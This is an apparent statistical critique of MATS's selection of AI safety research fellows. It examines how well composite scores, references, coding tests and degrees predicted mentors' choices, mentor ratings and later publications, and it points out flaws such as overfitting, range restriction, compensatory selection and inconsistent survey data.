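### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

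MATS uses the AUC to measure how well the composite score predicts which applicants mentors choose. The AUC is the chance that a random applicant whom mentors chose has a higher score than a random applicant they didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all empirical applicants (147 chosen, 1,536 not) and 0.68 for the 791 who got as far as applying to mentors.

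The 0.82 is flattering. Of the 1,536 people nobody chose, 892 never reached a mentor, mostly because their scores were too low. Taken together, the two AUCs imply that a chosen applicant had a higher score than one of those 892 about 93% of the time:

(0.823 × 1,536 − 0.678 × 644) / 892 ≈ 0.93

This is hardly a test of the score, because the score had decided that those people would go no further.

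The 0.68 probably errs in the other direction, because of range restriction. A predictor looks weaker when we study only people who have already done well on it, because they differ less from one another. Graduate schools have argued for years about this problem with the GRE, an American entrance test. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* followed students at Vanderbilt University and concluded that the test was unlikely to be much help in predicting who would succeed. The researchers acknowledged that those students had scored roughly 100 points above the national average on each part. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objects that such a study shows only that other things decide who succeeds among people with strong reasoning skills. It can't show how applicants with low scores would have done, because hardly any got in.

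MATS mentors likewise saw few applicants with low scores. If they had reviewed all 1,683 people, the AUC would probably have been between 0.68 and 0.82, since they would have rejected many of the low scorers but perhaps not all.

Even 0.68 is modest, as it means the score puts nearly one pair in three in the wrong order. The choice of weights hardly matters. Among 480 applicants with a full set of grades, MATS's weights had an AUC of 0.67, and weighting all five parts equally did just as well. The weights that best fitted mentors' choices reached 0.71, but MATS seems to have tested them on the same people it fitted them to, which inflates the result. Those weights gave research skills 57%, mathematics 23% and machine-learning engineering nothing. The engineering grade may overlap with the others, so mentors didn't necessarily ignore it. Still, the result fits what MATS told applicants in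 January 2026, that machine-learning experience was helpful but not required.

*MATS fellow selection* recommends that the next round turn away the bottom 30% to 40% of applicants who now reach mentors, on the grounds that mentors almost never choose them. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which sorts 575 applicants at the mentor stage into ten groups by score, contradicts that claim. Mentors chose 19% of the lowest group, 7% of the second lowest and 30% of the third lowest, compared with 38% of the top group. A cutoff at 30% would have removed about 32 of the 130 people mentors chose in the table, or about a quarter.

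Some of those 32 probably reached mentors by another route. MATS let through 133 people with lower scores because the language model had judged them a good match for a particular mentor or team. Of these, 15 were matched with a mentor who runs a separate selection. Mentors chose 13 of the other 118 (11%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. The score alone would have ruled out those 13.

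### References, earlier applications and tests

Employers told MATS that they rely on recommendations from colleagues, and MATS mentors seem to have similar preferences. Applicants could name two referees, and MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts these referees by where they work. Mentors chose 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. The second group includes 412 people with no classifiable reference, whom the table leaves out. Mentors chose only three of them, and many may never have finished applying.

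| Referee's workplace | Applicants with such a referee | Chosen | Chosen among applicants with other referees only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 11.6% |

Having a university referee made little difference, even if the referee worked on AI. Applicants whose referees came from industry outside AI did much worse than others, which is discouraging for people moving from ordinary software jobs. Applicants with a referee in AI safety had an advantage, but this may be partly because they had more relevant research to show. About three-quarters of the people mentors chose had no referee in AI safety.

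According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, people who had applied to MATS before also did better, with mentors choosing 15.2% of them and 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of this gap to returning applicants passing the central review more often. Among empirical applicants who reached mentors, however, mentors chose 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, even though the two groups' average scores were nearly the same (2.51 and 2.44). This contradicts MATS's statement that mentors treat the two groups much alike after the central review.

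Reapplying may not itself have improved applicants' chances. People who came close the first time are more likely to reapply, and some will have spent the time in between on another programme or a research project. MATS asked only whether someone had applied before, so it can't separate these explanations. For its winter 2027 round, MATS encouraged rejected applicants to try again and said it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

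Earlier involvement in AI safety only weakly predicted who was admitted. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counts the kinds of involvement each applicant reported, such as courses and research programmes, and this count had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Years of involvement did a little better, at 0.60, among the 1,235 people whose answers MATS could use. The best of these predictors, with an AUC of 0.65, was how closely the order in which applicants put AI risks matched MATS's reference ordering. Mentors chose 15% of the fifth of applicants who matched it best and 4% of the fifth who matched it worst.

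The coding test has the longest record. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that scores on a standard test predicted admission to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, although they had almost no relationship with the ratings mentors later gave. Cohort 10.0 took a different test, which had an AUC of 0.61 among people who reached mentors, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*

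MATS also let 14 people through to mentors because their coding results were in the top 10%, and mentors chose five of them. MATS concluded that this route had added clear value, because mentors chose none of the 14 lowest scorers who had come through normally. But those low scorers averaged 0.06 out of 4, so the language model had probably never graded most of them properly. A fairer comparison is with all empirical applicants at that stage, of whom mentors chose 19%. The rate for the coding group was 36%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 61%, so the route may have been no better than the usual one.

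### What different mentors looked for

An applicant's chances also depended on which mentors they applied to. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical mentors by subject and estimates how much each grade mattered to each group. In the table, a positive number means people with a higher grade were more likely to be on a mentor's list, if their other grades were the same.

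| Mentors' subject | Applied | Chosen | Research skills | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how AI models work inside) | 604 | 41 | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 699 | 60 | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| AI control and oversight | 627 | 59 | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

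Each number is the change in the log odds of being chosen when an applicant's grade is one standard deviation higher. An effect of +1.16 roughly triples the odds, and −0.43 cuts them by about a third. So a mathematician with little engineering experience would probably have done best with the interpretability mentors, and a software engineer who works well with others would have had better chances in control and oversight. According to the commentary, control and oversight mentors counted mathematics strongly against applicants, but the effect in the table is small and positive.

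These estimates are rough because each group chose only 41 to 60 people and about half of the applicants lacked a full set of grades. The negative effect of soft skills for evaluation mentors is especially odd, and may come from overlap between the grades or from what the language model's soft-skills grades measured.

Individual mentors and teams varied even more. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares how 25 of them ranked applicants with the applicants' scores. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.60 to +0.88 and was positive for 16 of the 25. Many of the rankings had only five to eight names, so even mentors who broadly agreed with the scores could easily have had a negative correlation.

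Policy applicants were scored on a separate rubric, and research ability mattered there too. In MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the research grade alone had an AUC of 0.79 among 423 applicants, higher than the grades for analytical writing or soft skills. Mentors chose none of the 91 applicants with a research grade of 2 or lower. A policy professional who had never done research would probably have struggled to get in, whatever their seniority.

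### Applicants' degrees

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* sorts completed applications by level of education.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
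| 10.0 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then apparently fell sharply. Up to cohort 9.0, the table shows the opposite of the commentary, which describes a slow trend towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications and a growing share of bachelor's degrees.

The 8% doctoral share in cohort 10.0 is probably an artefact of a changed question. The categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, because the analysis leaves out applicants with no recorded level. If those blanks had been spread evenly, every category would have shrunk by about a quarter. But the bachelor's share stayed the same, while the master's share fell by four points and the doctoral share by 20. If the recorded shares were accurate, doctoral applicants would have halved, from about 360 to about 180, while bachelor's applicants rose from about 450 to about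 770. It's hard to think of anything MATS did that would have driven away only people with doctorates.

MATS shortened its application form that year, and the new version asked directly whether people were currently studying. Earlier forms may well have counted doctoral students as doctoral, while the new one may have recorded them separately or used an answer that the analysis didn't recognise. If so, the 8% covers only people who had finished their doctorates. Counting doctoral students made a similar difference in the winter 2023–24 cohort, raising the doctoral share from 10% to 28%. The true doctoral share of applicants in 2026 could be from 8% to 33%, depending on how many of the missing quarter have doctorates or are studying for them.

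MATS has the education level of nearly everyone who completed an application for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 (4,812 applications in all) and knows whom it accepted, but it gives no admission rate for any degree. The nearest substitute is to compare the 28% of fellows at doctoral level in winter 2023–24 with the 20% of applicants at that level in the next cohort. If the two rounds attracted similar people, and both figures include doctoral students, applicants at doctoral level were about one and a half times as likely as others to get in. But only 18 fellows were at doctoral level, and about 13 would have been expected if degrees made no difference, so the gap could be due to chance.

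## Whether background predicted mentor ratings and publications at MATS

MATS has also compared fellows' applications with their later performance, measured by mentors' ratings for cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 and by publications for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. Every model included education as a predictor, so this is the most direct test of whether a degree mattered. *MATS fellow selection* concludes that applications predict little about performance and advises readers, "Don't over-optimize."

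### The predictors of mentor ratings

Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, and MATS averages the four into one rating out of ten. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four scores mostly rise and fall together, so averaging them loses little information.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fits a separate regression for each cohort, because the information MATS held about applicants changed over time. A regression finds the weighted sum of the predictors that comes closest to the actual ratings. The predictors were:

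- level of education, in four steps (no college, bachelor's, master's, doctoral)
- the score on a coding test
- three counts of the skills and topics in the person's application: those they were familiar with, those they had applied and those they were expert in
- from cohort 8.0 onwards, reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety

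That makes five predictors for cohort 7.0 and nine for the other two cohorts. The predictors don't include field of study or years of work. The education scale probably also treats each step as worth the same, so if a doctorate helped and a master's didn't, the model would understate the value of a doctorate.

### How much the models explain

MATS left out fellows with missing information, so its models cover 57 of the 76 fellows with ratings in cohort 7.0, 67 of 106 in 8.0 and 55 of 93 in 9.0. The predictors accounted for 7.7%, 33.9% and 26.4% of the variation in ratings (R²), respectively. MATS describes this as less than 25% in every cohort, but the figures for 8.0 and 9.0 in its own table are higher.

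All three figures flatter the models. Adding a predictor can't lower R², even if the predictor is a column of random numbers, because the regression will find some accidental pattern in it. With p random predictors and n people, R² averages p / (n − 1). For nine predictors and the 55 fellows of cohort 9.0 that is 0.17, nearly two-thirds of the reported figure. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

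For cohort 8.0:

1 − (1 − 0.339) × 66 / 57 ≈ 0.23

| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | R² | Average R² with random predictors | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.077 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.339 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.264 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The negative value for cohort 7.0 means the five predictors did slightly worse than random numbers would on average. By the standard significance test, random numbers would match or beat the 8.0 model less than once in a hundred tries, and the 9.0 model about once in ten. So only cohort 8.0 gives clear evidence that the predictors as a whole were related to ratings.

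MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, a summary of these analyses, gives different sample sizes for the same models (37, 58 and 55). With those, the adjusted values would be −0.07, 0.22 and 0.12, which changes nothing important. With either set of sample sizes, all the adjusted values are below 0.25, so MATS's claim about 25% happens to be true of them.

Even the best model predicts fellows' ratings only roughly. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the middle half of the 8.0 ratings fell between about 6.6 and 7.75, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9. The model's adjusted R² is 0.23, so a fellow whose predicted rating was one standard deviation above average would typically be rated about 0.4 points above the average fellow.

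Part of the problem may be that mentor ratings are hard to predict from anything. MATS also has reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades had rank correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentor ratings in the three cohorts. If grades on plans written during the programme predict mentor ratings so poorly, an application written months earlier is unlikely to predict them much better.

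### Reviewers' scores, skills and degrees

MATS also tested whether counting the skills in people's applications could replace reviewers' judgement. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, a language model sorted past fellows' skills, and MATS compared the resulting counts with the four reviewers' scores. The last row of the table shows the main models from above, and the adjusted values use the same formula.

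| Predictors | 8.0: R² | 8.0: adjusted | 9.0: R² | 9.0: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill counts only | 0.047 | 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.01 |
| Reviewers' scores only | 0.161 | 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.12 |
| Skill counts and reviewers' scores | 0.201 | 0.13 | 0.212 | 0.10 |
| Both, plus education and coding test | 0.339 | 0.23 | 0.264 | 0.12 |

The number of skills fellows listed, at any level, had almost no predictive value. Reviewers' scores predicted better, with an adjusted R² of 0.12 in both cohorts. Random predictors would fit as well less than 1% of the time in cohort 8.0 and about 2.5% of the time in cohort 9.0. The effect is still modest. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, so of two randomly chosen fellows, the one with the higher predicted rating would have the higher actual rating about 61% of the time.

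MATS's accounts differ on which of the four scores mattered most. The analysis of mentor ratings mentions research independence, while the summary says that publication record predicted both ratings and later papers. For both scores, reviewers judged research that the applicant had already done. Many people get research experience during a doctorate, but an applicant without one could also score well.

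The weight on education is hard to interpret in the later two cohorts. Once a model includes publication record and research independence, that weight shows only whether a degree adds something beyond the research experience that usually comes with it. If doctorate holders got higher ratings entirely because they had published more, the weight would be about zero, and a reader might wrongly conclude that doctorate holders did no better than anyone else.

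MATS's commentary gives no figure for education in any cohort. It says that no feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, and that the samples were too small to calculate confidence intervals for individual predictors. The totals still put some limits on how much education could have contributed.

For cohort 7.0, which had no reviewers' scores, the whole model explained 7.7% of the differences in ratings among the 57 fellows. Education can't have explained more than that, so its correlation with ratings was at most 0.28 in either direction. Education's share was probably smaller, since the 7.7% also includes whatever the coding test and the skill counts picked up by chance.

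The last two rows of the table show how the adjusted fit changed in the later cohorts when MATS added education and the coding test together. It barely moved in 9.0, from 0.10 to 0.12, but rose from 0.13 to 0.23 in 8.0. The coding test is unlikely to explain all of the 8.0 increase, because on its own it accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ratings, so education may have mattered in that cohort. But the last row covers 67 fellows and the row above it covers 86, and leaving out 19 people could easily produce a change of that size. Even if education did matter, the totals can't show whether fellows with higher degrees got higher or lower ratings.

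### Publications

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* again uses education, the coding test and the skill counts as predictors, this time of who has published at least one paper since the programme. It adds the four reviewers' scores for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. Because the outcome is yes or no, MATS measures the fit by AUC, as it did for admissions.

| Cohort | Fellows | Published | AUC | 95% interval | Rough AUC with random predictors |
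|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.70 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.54–0.94 | 0.76 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.56–0.97 | 0.88 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.75 |

MATS calls this a moderate signal, but it tested each model on the same people it had fitted the model to. It says the AUCs are probably optimistic for this reason and would fall on new fellows. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how optimistic they are. In cohort 9.0, nine random predictors would explain about 10% of the differences between fellows by chance. That would put the average predictions for the 13 who published and the 74 who didn't nearly one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.75, the same as MATS's real predictors got.

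The results for the other cohorts look much the same. The 8.0 model did worse than random numbers usually would, but this may be because some common software shrinks a model's weights to limit overfitting, which would lower the figure for random numbers too. The lower ends of the intervals, between 0.54 and 0.59, would show that the models beat guessing only if MATS had calculated the intervals in a way that accounts for the fitting, and it doesn't say that it did.

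These figures are not evidence on whether background predicted publication, because with 21 people and nine predictors almost any result was possible. Fitting a model to one cohort and testing it on the next would be a better check. MATS could do this with the data it has, since cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 share a set of predictors.

Among the individual predictors, the reviewers' score for publication record contributed most to predicting later publications in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. MATS finds this unsurprising, since the score describes the applicant's earlier papers. The finding is plausible and consistent with the results for the same reviewers' scores and mentor ratings, but it comes from the same overfitted models. It is also weak evidence about degrees, because an undergraduate with two papers would presumably score higher than a doctoral student with none.

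The models also leave out many of the fellows most likely to publish. MATS counts each person under their last phase, so anyone who continued from cohort 8.0 to the extension appears under 8.1. That left only 21 people under 8.0 and 75 under 8.1, and MATS gives no models for the extension phases. Extension fellows had published more often than those who stopped after the main programme, at 94% versus 62% for cohort 6, 80% versus 70% for cohort 7 and 63% versus 48% for cohort 8. If stronger backgrounds helped people get into the extension, the models would miss that, because they compare only fellows who stopped after the main programme.

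Cohort 9.0 doesn't have this problem, because its extension fellows still appear in the main group, but the cohort had only about six months to publish. Thirteen of the 87 fellows had published according to the model's data, or 12 according to another MATS table. A paper that comes out within six months may well have been a quick project or one already under way, so the model for this cohort is mostly about how quickly fellows published.

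MATS's documents also differ on how it handled missing information. According to the publication analysis, MATS left out people with incomplete records. According to the summary, this removed too many fellows, so MATS filled the gaps with averages instead. The summary is probably right, since the 9.0 model includes all 87 people in the records. If so, someone with no recorded education would have been counted as having an average education, which would weaken any measured link between degrees and publishing.

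### The coding test

The coding test shows the clearest contrast between getting in and doing well. Applicants to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 all took the same test, from the testing company CodeSignal. In the table, the AUC is for admission, and the other columns give rank correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings among the 57, 70 and 71 fellows for whom MATS had both.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Overall rating | Domain skill | Research execution | AI safety knowledge | Mission alignment |
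|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.04 | +0.05 | −0.14 |

Test scores predicted admission fairly well, partly because the people choosing fellows could probably see them. MATS also recorded a zero for anyone it judged to have cheated, and presumably admitted few of them.

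Among fellows, however, higher CodeSignal scores did not go with higher mentor ratings in any of the three cohorts. The average correlation, weighted by the number of fellows in each cohort, was about −0.09 (95% interval −0.23 to +0.06). MATS calls this pattern the "CodeSignal paradox" and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

An outside measure gave a similar result for cohort 10.0 and its newer coding test. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the groups that MATS fellows can join, and they designed a five-hour research-engineering task for applicants. Among the 87 people who completed it, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a rank correlation of +0.15 between the coding test and the task (interval −0.08 to +0.36). MATS's admission score had a correlation of +0.05 with the task. Two programming tests should correlate more strongly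 than that, so either they measured quite different skills or the way these 87 people came to take the task hid the relationship.

MATS still tests coding. According to MATS, applicants to the empirical track for winter 2027 who advanced far enough had to take a coding assessment lasting three to five hours.

### How admission can hide a real effect

Background may matter more than the results for admitted fellows suggest, because MATS chose these fellows partly for their backgrounds. In cohort 9.0, MATS found that the average of the four reviewers' scores predicted who got an offer, with an AUC of 0.72. Applicants who looked weak on one trait needed to look strong on another to get in, which can make a useful trait appear useless among those admitted.

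Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people apply and half of them have a doctorate. In each half, 60 people have a weak research portfolio, 30 a good one and 10 an outstanding one. A mentor would give a rating of 6 to someone with a weak portfolio and no doctorate. A good portfolio adds one point to that rating, an outstanding portfolio adds two and a doctorate adds one. The programme adds up these points for each applicant and admits everybody with at least two.

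| | Applicants | Average rating if everyone took part | Admitted | Average rating of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 100 | 7.5 | 40 | 8.25 |
| No doctorate | 100 | 6.5 | 10 | 8.0 |

In this example, a doctorate would add a full point to any applicant's rating, and doctorate holders are four times as likely to be admitted. Among those admitted, though, doctorate holders are rated only a quarter of a point higher, because all ten people without a doctorate have outstanding portfolios, while 30 of the 40 doctorate holders have only good ones. With groups this small and ratings as variable as the real ones, a quarter-point difference would be too small to detect.

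The result can even reverse if the programme overvalues doctorates and counts them as two points. It then admits all 100 doctorate holders, including those with weak portfolios, and the same ten other people. The doctorate holders' average rating falls to 7.5, half a point below the others' average, although a doctorate still adds a point to any individual's rating. An analyst looking only at fellows would conclude that doctorates lower ratings.

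Height helps in basketball, but *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) found no significant correlation between height and a standard measure of players' contributions among 540 players in the National Basketball Association, the top professional league in North America. The players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches tall, so a lack of variation in height doesn't explain the result. A short player has to be exceptional at nearly everything else to get into the league.

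This makes compensation different from range restriction, though both can happen at once. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a course that admitted the top 20% by the sum of their entrance test scores and school grades, which were unrelated. Among those admitted, the two had a correlation of −0.71. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but only 0.37 among those admitted. Removing the influence of grades raised it to 0.40, and range restriction accounted for the rest of the gap.

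A regression with several predictors, such as MATS's, makes a similar correction. In the invented example, comparing only people with outstanding portfolios would recover the doctorate's full one-point advantage (9 against 8). MATS's joint models are therefore better evidence on education than a simple comparison of fellows with and without doctorates, but they can correct only for traits that MATS recorded. Mentors in these cohorts also chose fellows using their own tasks and interviews, so a fellow with a thin CV may have impressed a mentor in ways that none of the nine predictors measure.

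Huber and colleagues go further and argue that the lack of a correlation can be evidence that a test works. If a programme let high scores on a worthless test make up for weaknesses elsewhere, the high scorers it admitted would be weaker on the traits that matter, and test scores would correlate negatively with success. This happened in their simulations even when the programme rejected only 5% of applicants. A correlation reliably at zero would therefore suggest a useful test.

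The coding results fit this account in one respect. The test's most negative correlations were mostly with AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, while those with domain skill and research execution were close to zero, as we would expect if strong programmers could get in with less to show on AI safety. But we can't tell from the overall correlation of −0.09 whether the test is useful. Its interval includes zero, which would suggest a useful test on Huber and colleagues' argument, and clearly negative values, which would suggest a worthless one.

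In one simulation, a programme admitted the top 10% of applicants on four equally useful measures, one of them a test, and 60% of those admitted finished their degrees. Dropping the test cut this to 55.1%. When the test was worthless, dropping it raised the rate from 52.0% to 55.1%. The near-zero correlations among MATS fellows are compatible with either a useful test or a worthless one, so MATS's recommendation to drop its test is more confident than its evidence allows.

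The same argument can excuse any failed predictor. Someone who believes in doctorates could answer every null result by saying that admission had hidden the effect. *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable* quotes the abstract of a 1970s paper in *Science*, which argues that measures used to admit graduate students "must have low correlations" with their later success. If so, results from admitted people alone will often fail to distinguish a good measure from a bad one.

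Zimmermann and colleagues tested four statistical methods that use all applicants' scores, including those of rejected people, to estimate what the correlation would have been if everyone had been admitted. Three of the methods came close to the true value on average, but at a 10% admission rate, which is similar to MATS's, individual estimates were still typically off by about 0.1. They also describe a study of learner drivers in which people who had failed the theory test took the practical test anyway. This let the researchers check one of the methods against the actual correlation, and it did well.

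MATS has the application records needed to try correcting for the effects of selective admission. The correction methods assume that admission depended only on information in those records, but mentors also used their private judgement. The corrected figures would therefore be better than the present ones but not fully reliable.

### Earlier research, degrees and field of study

The link between reviewers' scores and mentor ratings is the best-supported finding. It was about equally strong in both cohorts that had the scores, even though fellows had already been selected on them. Such selection usually weakens a link, so the scores would probably predict better among all applicants than they did among fellows. They still predict too weakly to rank two good applicants with any confidence.

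The reviewers' scores also seem to include most of what a good reference adds. In cohort 9.0, fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average mentor rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the others. Such references helped people get in, but when *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations* added this information to a model that already had the reviewers' scores, R² stayed at 0.183.

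The evidence on degrees is much weaker. Education can't have explained much of the difference in ratings among the 57 fellows of cohort 7.0, and it may or may not have contributed in 8.0. MATS doesn't publish the average ratings of fellows with and without a doctorate for any cohort. That comparison would be simple to make and would show which group was rated higher on average, though selection would distort it as the invented example shows.

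Nobody has tested field of study. The closest available clue is where fellows' referees worked in cohort 9.0, since students often ask their professors for references:

| Referee's workplace | Fellows with such a referee | Average rating with | Average rating without |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, AI or machine learning | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| University, other science or engineering | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 |
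| University, social science, humanities or policy | 10 | 7.44 | 7.44 |
| AI industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 |

Fellows with a referee from academic AI had lower mentor ratings than the rest, and the nine with a referee from another science or engineering subject had higher ones. If a referee's subject indicates the fellow's own, newcomers from physics or biology may have done at least as well as people trained in machine learning. Either gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about half a point for the academic AI group and about three-quarters of a point for the nine fellows. A physicist also probably had to be unusually impressive to be selected by reviewers and mentors looking for AI research, which could help explain the higher ratings.

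In cohort 10.0, MATS gave less weight to research from distant fields. It could check whether that was justified using the ratings mentors gave past fellows, whose applications it already holds.

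## How survey, profile and publication counts change the picture

Mentors rate fellows during the programme, so their ratings can't show what fellows did later. MATS follows later outcomes with a survey of its alumni and a tracker of their publications, but the two can give very different figures for the same cohort. In cohort 8.1, the extension phase after the summer 2025 programme, 33% of survey respondents reported a publication, while the tracker lists one for 63% of the cohort. A discrepancy that large could easily create or hide a difference between people with and without a doctorate.

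### Publications in the survey and the tracker

The 123 people who answered MATS's survey in the third quarter of 2025 came from cohorts 1.0 to 8.1. MATS doesn't give a response rate, but it later reported a total of 446 fellows in a call for applicants, so the rate was about 28% if everyone got the survey. *Where do MATS alumni go* breaks down the answers of 106 respondents by cohort, from 4.0 onwards. The tracker starts with cohort 5.0, and MATS analysed it in documents dated May 2026. The survey counts below are MATS's percentages multiplied by the number of respondents.

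| Last phase attended | Survey respondents reporting a publication | Fellows with a publication in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| 5.1 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6.0 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| 6.1 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7.0 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| 7.1 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8.0 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
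| 8.1 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9.0 | not surveyed | 12 of 87 (14%) |

Most of the gap for 8.1 comes from timing. These fellows took part in the main programme in the summer of 2025 and then began a six-month extension, so those who answered the survey had barely reached the stage when fellows usually write up their results. The tracker figures are probably from the spring of 2026, more than six months after the survey.

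Differences between the people who answered the survey and those who didn't are very unlikely to explain the gap. If the tracker includes the six respondents who had published, it also has publications for 41 of the 57 fellows who didn't answer, or 72%. People who ignore a survey are unlikely to be twice as successful at publishing as those who fill it in. MATS also counted a blank answer as a "no", which probably lowered the survey figure for 8.1 a little further, since someone a few weeks into an extension has little reason to answer a question about what they have published since MATS.

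The survey and the tracker nearly agree for cohort 6.0, although its members had had about a year to publish by the time of the survey and nearly two by the time of the tracker. Perhaps most of those who were going to publish did so within the first year. Or the 11 survey respondents may have been more productive than the rest of the cohort, which offset their having had less time. With so few respondents, one more who had published would have raised the survey figure by nine points.

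In the older cohorts combined (5.0 to 7.1), 49 of 63 survey respondents (78%) reported a publication, while the tracker lists one for 146 of 199 fellows (73%). Respondents had the higher rate even though they answered months before the tracker count, so people who had published were probably somewhat more likely to reply. The whole difference comes from cohort 5, where all ten respondents had published. MATS doesn't define a publication for either source, so alumni may also have counted blog posts that the tracker leaves out.

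Time is a bigger problem for anyone comparing backgrounds across cohorts. The doctoral share of MATS applicants rose from 20% in cohort 6.0 to 28% in 9.0. If the fellows changed in the same way, an analyst who pooled every cohort would find the most doctorates among the fellows with the fewest papers, because the later cohorts had less time to publish. Using citations would make this worse, because they take longer to build up than papers. Fellows whose last phase was 5.0 average 42 citations, against 38 for 6.1, although a much larger share of the 6.1 fellows have published.

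Even within one cohort, an early publication count probably favours people who arrived with research experience. They know how to write a paper and where to submit it, and some bring half-finished work with them. A software engineer may need a year to produce a first paper of the same quality.

### The survey's table of employers

*Where do MATS alumni go* also gives the share of each cohort's respondents at an AI safety organisation, which ranges from 83% to 100%, and the share at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), which ranges from 50% to 100%. These shares amount to about 101 and 86 of the 106 respondents, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups.

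One person can be in both, for example on a safety team at Anthropic. But the table lists all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 at frontier labs, when they were finishing the MATS programme or had just begun its extension. It also lists all four respondents from 5.1 there. When MATS followed up 18 people from the 5.1 extension in December 2024, it found one at a leading AI company, in a job outside safety. Some of the others could have joined one in the following nine months, but it is hard to believe that all four respondents were at frontier labs.

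In its summary, MATS gives yet another figure, that 50% to 80% or more of respondents work for an AI safety non-profit or company. The error in the table most likely comes from a mistake in the code that sorted the employers. Counting blanks as "no" can't explain it, because that would lower the shares. Until MATS corrects the table, it can't be used to judge placement for respondents of any background.

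The summary and the table also differ on how MATS helped. The summary says alumni mostly credited their connections and a stronger CV, and mentioned skills less often. In the table, the most common answer is better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. MATS's interpretation holds only if the last three are combined, for a total of 75 mentions, some of them probably from the same people.

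### Two figures of 80%

In its call for applicants to cohort 9.0, MATS said 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. The cutoff is sensible because it gives everyone counted some time to find a job. The call for summer 2026 dropped the cutoff and said about 80% of all alumni work in the field and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In a later post, MATS widened the second claim to founders of "organizations or research teams". Both percentages stayed the same, so MATS may have reused the old figures with new descriptions.

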